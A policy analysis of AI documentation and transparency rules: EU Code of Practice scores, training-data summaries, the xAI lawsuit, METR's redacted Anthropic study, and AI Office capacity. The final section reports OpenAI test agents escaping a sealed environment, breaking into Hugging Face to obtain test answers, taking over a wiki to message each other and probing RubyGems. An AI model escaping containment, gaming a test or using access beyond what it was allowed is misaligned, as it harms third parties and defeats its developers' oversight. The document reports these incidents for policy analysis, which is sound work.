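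| Subject | Average share of points, 2025 |
| --- | --- |
| Properties of the training data | 15% |
| How people use the model | 25% |
| Computing power, energy and emissions | 26% |
| Impact | 29% |
| How the company acquired its data | 31% |
| Release of the model | 69% |
| Acceptable use policy | 69% |
| Safeguards for customers' products | 75% |

The lower half of the table covers documents that customers need anyway or that protect the company in a dispute. The upper half includes much of the information that the Model Documentation Form reserves for authorities.

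The 2025 edition also gives a rough idea of what companies publish without being asked. The seven that prepared their own reports averaged 54 points, while the six that the researchers had to investigate averaged 25. The second group may care less about transparency, so 25 is probably too low for the industry as a whole, but 54 is too high because the first group was responding to a request. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to the index's own page, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*.

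### What signatories publish

Eight of the companies in the 2025 index had signed at least part of the Code. The table shows their total scores and whether they disclosed enough to earn a point on each of three indicators. The first indicator resembles a row in the Form, and the other two cover information that belongs in a Model Report and that developers often put in system cards.

| Signatory | Score | Training compute | Results of risk tests at release | Names of outside risk evaluators |
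| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IBM | 95 | yes | yes | yes |
| Writer | 72 | yes | no | no |
| Anthropic | 46 | no | yes | yes |
| Google | 41 | no | no | no |
| Amazon | 39 | no | no | yes |
| OpenAI | 35 | no | yes | yes |
| Mistral | 18 | no | no | no |
| xAI (safety chapter only) | 14 | no | no | no |

Microsoft, another signatory, declined to take part.

These scores are mostly a baseline. The companies had chosen their flagship models in May 2025, before the Code existed, and *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* says it is too early for the Code to have affected the scores. Signatories averaged 11.2 points more than non-signatories, mainly because they disclosed more about distribution and use. With so few companies, the gap depends heavily on which ones are included. Leaving out IBM reduces it to about 4 points, and leaving out AI21 Labs, the one high scorer that hadn't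 signed, increases it to about 19.

The researchers did see one effect on content. Google's latest safety framework covers harmful manipulation, which the Code lists as a systemic risk. The researchers also expected that some companies might publish to stay on good terms with the AI Office.

A German study from June 2026 comes closer to testing that. In *MÖVE*, Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) compared 39 models for use in public administration. They did the work for Bundesdruckerei, the state-owned company that prints Germany's identity documents. They turned the Form into 20 questions and looked for answers on developers' websites, in model cards and in technical papers. Each question was worth up to two points, and a model got two more if its developer had signed the Code, for a maximum of 42.

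The average was 26.9 points, or 64%. That is much higher than the index's average because the Form includes easy items such as the model's name, release date and licence. Developers did well on those and on architecture. They scored 11.5% on computing power and energy, and published nothing about energy use for 33 of the 39 models. They fully and publicly documented how they curated the data for only seven models.

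Models from signatories averaged 27.6 points and those from non-signatories 26.3. But one question gave two points for signing, and without it the signatories would be slightly behind, at 25.6. They also scored lower on training and data, and much lower on computing power and energy (5.6% against 16.7%). Dalerci and colleagues attribute this partly to the larger share of open models among the non-signatories.

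This is limited evidence that signing hasn't made much difference to what the public can read. The sample includes only four signatories (Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI). It also includes older models such as GPT-4o, whose providers have until August 2027 to prepare the documentation. A fair test would use only models released after the duties began.

*Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026) reports a broader search of more than 4.2 million repository cards on Hugging Face, the platform where developers share models, datasets and applications. A repository card is a page that describes what a repository contains. The search found 1,394 cards that referred to the AI Act in a relevant way, about one in 3,000. Most of these contained a short statement about compliance or responsibility, often without explaining how the developer had complied.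 Some repository owners told users in the EU that the Act applied to them.

The tiny share is weak evidence about the Code, since most repositories on the platform don't contain general-purpose models and a developer can publish good documentation without naming the Act. The content of the statements is better evidence, because even developers who had the Act in mind mostly wrote a sentence or two about it.

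None of these studies counts completed Forms or published summaries of Frameworks and Model Reports, so they do not show which signatories have published them. Signatories could have put a Form online without affecting any of the figures above.

### Apertus

The Swiss model Apertus shows what a developer can publish voluntarily. ETH Zurich and EPFL, the two Swiss federal institutes of technology, released it in September 2025 through their joint Swiss National AI Institute. The institute's model card, *Apertus* (2025), includes most of the facts in the table below. The middle column shows what the Form would give a company that builds on the model.

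| Item | Integrators, under the Form | Anyone, for Apertus 70B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of parameters | a range | 70 billion |
| Amount of training data | – | 15 trillion tokens |
| Computation used for training | – | about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, by estimate |
| Data curation | a short description | scripts that reconstruct the training data |
| Acceptable use policy | link or copy | public |

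The estimate uses the earlier rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token and puts Apertus below the Act's threshold for systemic risk. According to EPFL's *Apertus*, the team also published the training source code and intermediate versions of the model.

The institute also published at least part of its EU documentation. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, evaluates the training-content summaries that the Act requires. Its *Apertus* (2026) gives the model's summary an A for transparency and an A+ for usefulness, the best results in the lab's initial research. The lab's *Apertus v1.5* (2026) reports that the institute published a summary for version 1.5 too, last updated three days after the model's release in July 2026.

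That summary is compulsory, so it isn't evidence of voluntary publication. The model card also has a section headed "EU AI Act Transparency Documentation and Code of Practice", which suggests that the institute published something for the Code as well, though not necessarily a completed Form.

Apertus 70B got the highest transparency score in the German study, 38 out of 42. It lost two of the four missing points because Dalerci and colleagues do not count its developer as a signatory of the Code. On the questions taken from the Form, it scored 38 out of 40. The developer that came closest to publishing everything in the Form was therefore not among those the Code encourages to publish. Its developer is probably also exempt from the duty to write the documentation, because Apertus is an open-source model below the systemic-risk threshold.

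Apertus shows that publishing this much is practical for a large model. But it is poor evidence of what a company would do, because two public universities that promise a fully open model have no trade secrets to protect and strong reasons to publish.

### Why companies publish some things and withhold others

Competition explains much of the pattern. Companies spend heavily on computing power and may see the details as an advantage over their rivals. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* notes that the developers of the models thought to have used the most computing power disclose the least about it. IBM earned every point for disclosing the resources behind its model, and published an estimated cost of $10 million. But the model was small, so IBM probably gave up less by publishing these details than OpenAI or Google would.

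Competition can also encourage disclosure. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to businesses, and business customers want to know about the risks they take on. The EU's rules might weaken this incentive a little, because integrators who receive the documentation privately have less reason to press for its publication.

Copyright litigation gives companies a strong reason to say little about training data. Anthropic settled *Bartz v. Anthropic* for $1.5 billion, and a detailed public list of sources could help the next claimant. Only IBM disclosed the licensed data it had used, although the press widely reports licensing deals. But lawsuits over books and articles can't explain why companies withhold their energy use or training time, or why the German study found less public information on computing power and energy than on training and data.

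Fear of other lawsuits may affect what companies publish about risks. Twelve of the 13 companies in the 2025 index published tests of what their models could do, while four published risk test results at release. Good capability scores help sell a model, whereas publishing a risk could help someone who later sues over harm it causes.

Concern for their reputation seems to make companies disclose at least a minimum. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and all scored in the middle of the index. The researchers suggest that these companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from a very good one. The large response in 2024 fits this explanation, since companies knew a ranking was coming. Participation dropped a year later, and one company that declined said its team was too busy. The drop suggests that the pressure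 is weaker once a company can decline without much criticism.

California's SB 53 makes it harder to judge the Code's effect on publication from 2026 onwards. If OpenAI or Google now publishes a safety framework or a summary of its risk assessments, it may be doing so only because the law requires it.

The Form's rows on computing power, energy and architecture are a much better test of whether encouragement gets developers to publish, because SB 53 doesn't cover them. The evidence so far is that commercial developers usually leave out computing power and energy. For safety documents, the useful test cases are models that fall between the EU's and California's computing thresholds, such as the hypothetical Alder-1.

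### A count that would settle it

The most direct test would be for a researcher to list every model that a full signatory has placed on the EU market since 2 August 2025, excluding new versions of older models still in the grace period, and check whether the provider has published a completed Form for each. If not, the researcher would record which of the Form's rows are public elsewhere, and since when. The researcher should separately count open-source models that are exempt from the documentation duty.

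The most important rows are computing power, training time, energy, the amount of data and the measures against bias. Nearly all developers publish a model's name and licence, so including those rows would overstate how much developers disclose.

If 15 or more of the 21 full signatories had published most of those rows for their new models, a legal duty would mainly affect a few holdouts. If only three or four had, encouragement would not be working. The count should show large companies separately, because the public would learn little about the models most people use if the 15 were all small signatories. Comparing signatories with non-signatories such as Meta would help show whether the Code made any difference.

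Summaries of Frameworks and Model Reports should be counted separately, but they are harder to count because the commitment to publish them is conditional. An outsider who finds no summary can't tell whether the provider broke its commitment, used the exemption for similarly safe models or decided that publication was unnecessary. The AI Office could solve this by announcing how many Model Reports it has received and how many of the models have a public summary, without revealing the reports' contents.

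Counting the Forms wouldn't take long, because it only means searching for one standard form from 21 signatories. The 2025 index required a much larger search. For the six companies that hadn't submitted reports, the researchers used an AI agent alongside their own search. On average, the agent found information that the researchers had missed on 13 indicators per company, and missed information that they had found on eight. People still had to check whether what the agent found was relevant.

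## Would publication expose trade secrets or dangerous information?

Commercial developers mostly withhold information about their computing power, energy use and training data, citing competition and security. These reasons apply more to some rows of the Model Documentation Form than to others. A rival could gain a lot from knowing the data mix of the invented model Alder-1, but nothing from knowing its licence.

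Real disclosures also provide some evidence. The EU and California require developers to publish some information about their training data, and in November 2026 an outside evaluator published findings based on Anthropic's internal records.

### Sorting the Form's entries

Several rows contain facts that customers need anyway, such as the model's name, release date, licence and input formats. Publishing them does the provider almost no harm, because a competitor can usually get them by signing up as a customer.

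Among the other rows, information that tells a rival what to do is more sensitive than information that shows only what the provider spent. A rival that learned Alder-1's training compute would know how much compute was enough, but would still have to work out how to use it. The rows on design choices and data selection are closer to instructions. The provider's reasons for its choices may be the most valuable part, since they can reveal which alternatives failed.

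Attackers would find much less in the Form, which mostly covers how the provider built the model. Details of safeguards and their weaknesses belong in the Model Report. The main exception is the row on detecting illegal or unsuitable data. If the provider discards every page that contains one of 400 listed words, someone who knows the list can plant harmful text in the training data by avoiding those words.

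The table gives a rough sorting. The last column is a judgement about what a provider could publish at little risk.

| Entries | Who could use the details | Version that seems safe to publish |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name, release date, licence, formats, acceptable use policy | nobody; usually public already | everything |
| Number of parameters | rivals | a range |
| Architecture and design choices | rivals | the general type and its effects on the model's behaviour |
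| Computing power, training time, energy | rivals | wide ranges |
| Amount of training data | rivals | a wide range |
| How the provider obtained and selected data | rivals, and attackers to some extent | main sources, without their proportions |
| Data curation | rivals | a short outline |
| Detection of illegal content | attackers | the kinds of checks, without word lists or cut-offs |
| Measures against bias | rivals, slightly | a summary of methods |

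The Form already contains much of this public version as ranges and rounded figures meant for national authorities, so a provider could publish those entries without writing anything new.

National authorities receive the energy figure to two significant digits, and publishing it at that precision would partly undo the rounding of the training compute. Alder-1's 1.7 × 10⁴ megawatt-hours is about 6.1 × 10¹³ joules. If a reader assumes that the hardware performed between 2.5 × 10¹¹ and 6 × 10¹¹ operations per joule, the training compute comes out between 1.5 × 10²⁵ and 3.7 × 10²⁵ operations, a much narrower estimate than "about 10²⁵". If the provider instead published a range of 10,000 to 100,000 megawatt-hours, the same calculation would give anything from 9 × 10²⁴ to 2.2 × 10²⁶, so energy use is safe to publish as a range.

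Model Reports need more care because they include random samples of inputs and outputs, and a sample from a biological weapons test might be too dangerous to publish. The number of attempts and the success rate are much less dangerous, and they are what most readers want to know.

### What the EU makes providers publish about training data

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (24 July 2025) sets out how much detail providers must give in the summary. The summary is required for open-source models too, and it covers all stages of training. The required detail depends on where the data came from.

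| Source | What the provider must name | What it may describe in general terms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Free public datasets | each "large" dataset, with a link if there is one | smaller datasets |
| Data licensed from rightsholders | – | whether it has licences, and for text, images, audio or video |
| Other private datasets | the main ones that are publicly known | the rest |
| Scraped websites | its crawlers, and the top 10% of domains by amount of content | types of site, dates and crawler behaviour |
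| Its own users | – | which of its services supplied the data |
| Output of other AI models | general-purpose models on the market | other models, including its own unreleased ones |

The provider also gives the total amount of each type of data, but only by ticking one of three ranges. For text, the ranges are below 1 billion tokens, from 1 billion to 10 trillion, and above 10 trillion. Alder-1, trained on 13 trillion tokens, falls into the top range, as would a model trained on ten times as much.

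The Commission says it required specific details only where people need them to exercise their rights under EU law. It also gives reasons for most of the differences in the table. Providers must disclose more about public datasets because the contents are already public, and very little about licensed data because the rightsholders are parties to the agreements. Listing individual works, it says, would go beyond the "summary" that the Act requires.

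The reasoning about licences is slightly incomplete. The party to the agreement may be a publisher, a collecting society or a company that aggregates content, so a novelist whose publisher licensed her books may not know about it. She can't find out from the summary, because it doesn't name the licensor.

She may not find out about the public datasets either. The provider has to name only the large ones, meaning those that make up more than 3% of all the public data of that type it used. If public datasets supplied 4 trillion of Alder-1's tokens, the cut-off would be 120 billion. An archive of 200,000 novels, at 130,000 tokens each, comes to 26 billion tokens, so a general description would be enough. A smaller provider that used 500 billion tokens of public text would have to name the same archive, because its cut-off would be 15 billion. The threshold therefore lets the biggest users of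 data leave out datasets that smaller users must name, which seems hard to justify on grounds of either secrecy or rights.

The domain list is more revealing. A provider that scraped two million domains would have to list 200,000 of them, or 1,000 if it were a small or medium-sized company. The longer list would probably include a newspaper's website but not a novelist's small one. The European Commission recommends, but doesn't require, that providers tell rightsholders on request whether they scraped a domain that isn't listed.

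The Commission does not require providers to disclose the exact mix of sources, which is probably their most valuable secret, or precisely how they curate their data. It also left out the terms of licensing deals, which Google had wanted to protect. Microsoft had listed the models used to generate synthetic data among its secrets, but providers now have to name those that are on the market. The domain list could save a rival some work in deciding what to crawl. It could also show an attacker where to plant text for the next model, though the largest sites are easy to guess, and text planted now can't affect a model that has already finished training.

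The evidence on compliance is still limited. The AI Office has been able to enforce the duty only since 2 August 2026, and providers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply. A provider that doesn't comply risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office can check whether the provider filled in the template correctly, but won't check the training data work by work.

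Apertus got top grades from the AI Accountability Lab, which shows that an informative summary is possible. But Apertus is a fully open model, so its grades don't indicate what a commercial provider would lose by writing one.

### California's AB 2013 and the xAI lawsuit

California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI to publish summaries of their training data since 1 January 2026. Unlike SB 53, it has no threshold for computing power or company size. It covers systems and substantial updates released to Californians since January 2022, but exempts certain security, aviation and defence systems.

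Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, goes through the twelve topics that the law lists. Developers must cover:

- the sources or owners of the datasets, and what the data does for the system
- the kinds of data and the number of data points, for which ranges are enough
- whether the developer bought or licensed the data, and whether it includes copyrighted material or personal information
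- how and why the developer cleaned it
- when the developer collected it and first used it
- whether the developer used synthetic data

On paper this is more than the EU requires in some respects, since it includes the purpose of the data and the reasons for cleaning it. But the law requires only a "high-level summary" and, as the law firm Goodwin (2026) points out, doesn't specify how much information that means. It also has no equivalent of the EU's 3% threshold or list of domains.

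Developers have taken advantage of this. OpenAI's disclosure groups the data for all its systems into broad sources, such as public material, partnerships, users and human trainers, and synthetic data, and dates the start of collection to around 2018. It doesn't show what went into any particular model. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, also named only broad groups. LawAI, a legal think tank, notes that Anthropic published a summary too.

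xAI sued California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025, three days before the duty began. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes its argument that training datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public". If the state forces a company to publish a trade secret, the secret loses its value, and xAI argues that this takes its property without compensation, in violation of the Fifth Amendment. In a later motion, covered in Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*, it said the law "hands competitors a roadmap".

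xAI also argued that the law is unconstitutional because it compels speech, contrary to the First Amendment, and because it is too vague for a developer to know what to publish. The claim about vagueness somewhat weakens the one about secrets. If nobody knows how much detail the law requires, a developer can try a general summary first and may never have to reveal a secret. xAI could reply that the uncertainty is itself harmful, because a cautious developer might publish more than it has to.

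On 4 March 2026, District Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued. He accepted that, "hypothetically, datasets and details about them could be trade secrets", according to Chambers' legal guide *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). But xAI had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry, according to the order as quoted by the law firm Fisher Phillips. xAI hadn't identified its secrets precisely enough to separate them from general knowledge in the field, which PPC Land says the federal courts of that region require.

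xAI probably could have been more specific. Describing a trade secret in a public complaint would reveal it, but courts can let companies file such details under seal.

OpenAI and Anthropic had posted their summaries without apparent difficulty, according to an analysis on the legal site Mondaq. This makes it harder for xAI to argue that the law requires companies to reveal secrets. It's weaker evidence that disclosure is harmless, because the other companies may have found that a vague summary was enough. xAI has a better argument in the analysis's other point, that the law also covers systems released before it existed. Their developers had no warning that the data would become public. The EU addressed this by giving older models two extra years and letting providers explain which information they can't recover.

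On free speech, Judge Bernal treated the summaries as probably commercial speech and applied intermediate scrutiny. xAI wanted strict scrutiny, a more demanding test that requires the state to have a compelling interest and a rule tightly fitted to it.

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and its neighbours. In its reply brief it argued that even a partial account of its sources could tell rivals what data to collect. California answered that the law requires only high-level facts, which help people compare systems and judge where biases might come from, and that xAI still hadn't identified a specific secret. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) sets out a brief on the state's side, arguing that transparency laws can break up the companies' monopoly on information about their systems.

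The court heard the appeal on 18 November. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends, a fair question about a law with open-ended topics. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI. The duty to publish applies in the meantime, and the decision will cover only temporary relief.

The same court ruled on another set of Californian disclosure laws on 9 November. According to the Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026), the court found it likely unconstitutional to require companies to report climate-related risks or "Scope 3" emissions, which come from their suppliers and customers, but let the reporting of direct emissions go ahead. Training-data summaries seem closer to direct emissions, since they cover facts about the developer's own activities.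 A risk assessment under SB 53 looks more like the climate-risk reports. It would be strange if requirements to publish safety summaries had less legal protection than requirements to publish data summaries, because the commercial objection is weaker for safety. However, the analogy is loose, and no court has ruled on it.

### Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment

On 5 November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, published a study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The study is a different kind of disclosure from model documentation, but it went much deeper into a company's records than the Form does, and Anthropic decided line by line what the public could see.

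A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff had access from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed Anthropic staff about fifteen times and looked at internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic models for the work. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that METR kept control of its methods and conclusions but didn't ask to try the unreleased models.

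METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI itself accounted for most of the speed-up, perhaps 80%.

Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In the report's redaction summary, METR states that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it aimed to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

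Readers still got enough detail to dispute the benchmark analysis. They could see that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. They could also see that this estimate was fragile, because other reasonable ways of doing the analysis gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. The 1.4 figure may mean that Anthropic's earlier scores had been understated, which would make the recent rise look too steep.

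The benchmark data included models that Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that anyone looking only at public models could still have believed that progress, apart from one jump, had continued at its old rate. Anthropic therefore let METR publicly disclose that the company had better models in-house and roughly how good they were, which rivals would surely have liked to know.

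The withheld evidence was mostly about causes. METR's list of what it couldn't describe includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (how much more a developer gets from the same computing power), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR found no bottleneck that would hold back further acceleration, but readers have to accept this without seeing the analysis. They also can't see much of the reasoning behind the 80% estimate. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR said it could confidently rule out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but outsiders can't check that without the compute figures.

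These redactions are plausible on commercial grounds, because knowing which parts of training have run into limits, and which haven't, would help a rival decide where to put its researchers. Anthropic's stated reason also has a safety side, at least for people who think AI development is going too fast. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a slower pace in September. If speeding up every other laboratory is dangerous, then the same information is both a trade secret and a danger, and the usual distinction between the two objections doesn't help much.

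But Anthropic, which benefits from secrecy, also decided what was dangerous to publish, and an outsider can't tell whether a redaction was necessary or just convenient for the company. METR gave readers some help by negotiating the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them, and by publishing a table of the kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss.

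METR also disclosed several reasons to be careful about trusting it. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions. Halfway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion.

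Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but thought the report worth having on those terms, and suggested that Congress should see the full version. That would be a form of regulator-only access on top of partial publication. (METR also concluded that Anthropic's own public risk report from August had understated the acceleration, which the next section takes up.)

An earlier METR study suggests that what companies will let an evaluator publish depends a lot on the subject. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the risk that AI agents used inside the companies might act against their developers' wishes. METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. The studies also differed in other ways, so the comparison isn't clean, but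 it fits how the Form sorts information. Companies seem able to publish much of what an evaluator finds about risk, but they seem to become protective when the evidence explains how they make progress.

### Has publication harmed anyone?

None of these cases includes a documented example of a rival copying something from a published summary, or of an attacker using one. For commercial harm, this is weak evidence against the objection. xAI had a strong incentive to describe the damage in detail, and lawyers to help, but described it in general terms. However, xAI sued before it had to publish anything, and an appeals court normally considers only the evidence that the lower court had. xAI's appeal could therefore hardly have included new proof of harm from 2026, even if any existed.

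The bigger problem is that these disclosures were so cautious. Google couldn't have learned much from OpenAI's broad categories, and the EU deliberately left out the data mix. If nobody is harmed by a summary that contains no secrets, that supports publishing similar summaries, but it doesn't show whether a company could safely publish the exact mix or the reasons behind its design choices. Anthropic's redactions don't settle this either. They show what the company believes would help its rivals, but it may be wrong or overcautious, and readers can't tell from the redacted document.

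Commercial harm would also be hard to spot. A developer that improved its data after reading a competitor's summary would have no reason to announce it, and rivals have other ways to learn. In a separate lawsuit, xAI accused OpenAI of obtaining its secrets through former xAI employees. Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI* reports that the judge dismissed the case because xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used confidential information. No leak was proven, but the case shows that a company worried about its secrets thought it had lost some through former employees rather than a public document.

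There is no evidence yet on whether publication would harm security. Training-data summaries don't describe safeguards, and Anthropic's stated reason for its redactions concerned other developers rather than attackers. The lack of evidence doesn't show that publication is safe, because nobody has yet had to publish the riskiest parts of a Model Report.

A developer could fairly easily test whether publishing its Model Report would help attackers get past its safeguards. It could hire two groups of equally skilled testers, give one group the draft public version, and measure how long each takes to get past the safeguards. If the informed group is much faster, the developer could remove sections one at a time until the difference disappears. Developers already pay outsiders to attack their models before release, so the extra cost would be small, and the result would be better evidence than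 either side has offered so far.

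## Can a regulator do the job alone, and does the public use what is published?

Requiring developers to publish documentation is worthwhile only if it achieves something that confidential oversight doesn't. That depends on how well the AI Office handles files that only it can read, and on whether outsiders do anything useful with the documents companies already publish. Most of the evidence is less than a year old, because SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and the AI Office got its enforcement powers in August.

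### The AI Office's first requests

Before 2 August 2026, the AI Office could only engage with providers informally, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. It can now use Article 91 of the AI Act to demand documents and information, Article 92 to evaluate a model, and Article 93 to require a provider to fix a problem or take the model off the market. It can also interview company staff during an investigation, according to Fortune (2026).

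The first requests, sent on 24 August, had the title "Simple request for information". Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers in the EU, found them less simple than that. Providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their additional duties. Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner in charge of technology, described the contents in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission wanted to know:

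- how developers stop people, or an AI, from stealing a model, including through physical security
- how much access they give outside evaluators, and what they do with safety recommendations from outside
- how they monitor the use of a model after release

The Commission also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. A provider that doesn't answer gets another request, and after that the Commission can fine it.

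Large developers must cover some of the same subjects in the frameworks they publish in California. The AI Office can start from those frameworks and ask developers about anything vague in them, so publication may also save a regulator some work.

Virkkunen did not name the companies, but said that some providers hadn't received a request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them. In October, Euronews identified two of the companies as OpenAI and Anthropic, according to a summary in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Both had voluntarily handed over documents about incidents in which their AI agents broke into other organisations' systems. The AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. That is encouraging for anyone who would rely on the regulator, since it shows that the office examined what it received.

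But outsiders know about the gap only because a journalist found out. The Commission has disclosed the subjects of its requests, mostly in interviews and speeches, and its spokespeople confirm some contacts when reporters ask. The Commission doesn't seem to have published the requests or the answers. It could at least announce whom it asked, when the answers were due and whether they arrived, none of which is a trade secret.

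People can also bring information to the AI Office. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes three channels, each with a promise of confidentiality. Staff and others who work with a provider can use a whistleblower tool, and downstream providers can complain about the provider of a model they build on. The complaint tool for everyone else covers AI systems that the AI Office supervises. An independent researcher who finds a mistake in a model's published risk assessment doesn't fit any of these channels well and might have to write an ordinary letter.

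### Enough people to read the files?

The AI Office had 145 staff in July, including 34 on the regulation and compliance team and 38 on the AI safety team, according to Soares (2026) in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Other counts differ slightly. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* puts the unit that evaluates advanced models at 36 people. Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that Virkkunen told the European Parliament the safety unit had more than 40. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts. Fortune described that expansion as already under way, but Soares notes that it still depends on the EU's 2027 budget.

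METR's study of research acceleration at Anthropic covered one question at one company and took about two and a half full-time people eleven weeks, or 28 person-weeks. Studying ten providers in the same depth on each of the four systemic risks in the Commission's guidance (biological and similar attacks, loss of control, cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation) would take roughly 1,120 person-weeks. A team of 38 people working 44 weeks a year has about 1,670 person-weeks, so these studies would take up two-thirds of its year.

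So the task isn't hopeless, but the remaining third would have to cover new models, incidents and the routine reading of Model Reports. Some providers will probably also cooperate less readily than Anthropic did with METR. The Next Web reports that the AI Office and its outside evaluators struggled to access some leading models earlier in the year, including Anthropic's Mythos. In May, five members of the European Parliament warned the Commission that the Office's resources did not match its tasks.

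Virkkunen said that most of the safety unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. That expertise suits questions about hacking and stolen models, but it is less obviously useful for judging whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

The AI Office can borrow expertise, though. A Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts supports it, and Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, advises it on model testing. The panel held a special meeting on 9 October about incidents in which developers lost control of models. Its members sign declarations of confidentiality, according to the European Commission's page on the panel, so the AI Office could show Alder-1's Model Report to a member who knows biology without having to show it to anyone else. This partly answers the argument that only publication brings in outside specialists. But the panel has a fixed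 membership, and the person best placed to spot a particular mistake may not be on it.

More staff would not solve every problem. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that the AI Office enforces the rules using definitions that providers largely wrote themselves. Developers decide what counts as safe, which evaluation is conclusive and when to stop testing, and these decisions can be mistaken for technical ones. Her first example is from OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra. When the model refused a dangerous request during a capability test, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, on the assumption that the model could have complied. Alder-1's provider did the opposite in the earlier hacking example. OpenAI's choice is the more cautious one, and Martino Lena calls it defensible. But another developer could choose differently, and a reader comparing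 the two results would then be misled.

She proposes that the AI Office maintain a public list of the points in a model's life where such judgements arise. Providers would have to state what they decided at each point and why. She found all three of her examples in public documents, so her article is a case of an outsider learning from what developers publish.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026, the model-sharing platform Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The company did not know whose agent it was. Five days later, OpenAI said its own models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

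OpenAI had been testing how well its models could hack, with safety restrictions switched off, in an environment that was supposed to be sealed. The models used a previously unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet, inferred that Hugging Face probably held the answers to the test, and broke in to take them. California's Attorney General later said the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. OpenAI said it did not know it had lost control of the agents until Hugging Face reported the attack.

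Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* and Herbosch and Bastians's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) both report that OpenAI notified the AI Office of the break-in. The Next Web quotes a complaint from Brando Benifei, who had helped negotiate the AI Act for Parliament, that is therefore only partly right: "We learned of it from a corporate blog." It isn't clear from these accounts whether the notice came before or after the blog post.

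If the AI Office was told before the company published, Benifei's complaint still fairly describes regulator-only access. The Office would have known about the most serious incident of its kind, while Benifei, the member of Parliament best placed to ask questions about it, would have had to wait for publication. He also could not see what the Office did next. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology companies, called Europe's response "silence". The Office may have been working hard out of public view, although it had no formal powers until 2 August.

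Two older incidents became public in September. In one, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki for about two months and exchanged messages there in roughly 18,000 posts. In the other, they targeted RubyGems, an online library of software packages. Researchers said the agents had looked for ways to exploit a security flaw there. OpenAI said the agents had done harmless tasks and fetched public information, and that it couldn't confirm the rest.

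| OpenAI incident | Who revealed it | Formal report to the AI Office |
| --- | --- | --- |
| German-language wiki, spring 2026 | outside researchers | yes, on an unknown date |
| RubyGems, May 2026 | outside researchers | none by 18 September |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | yes |

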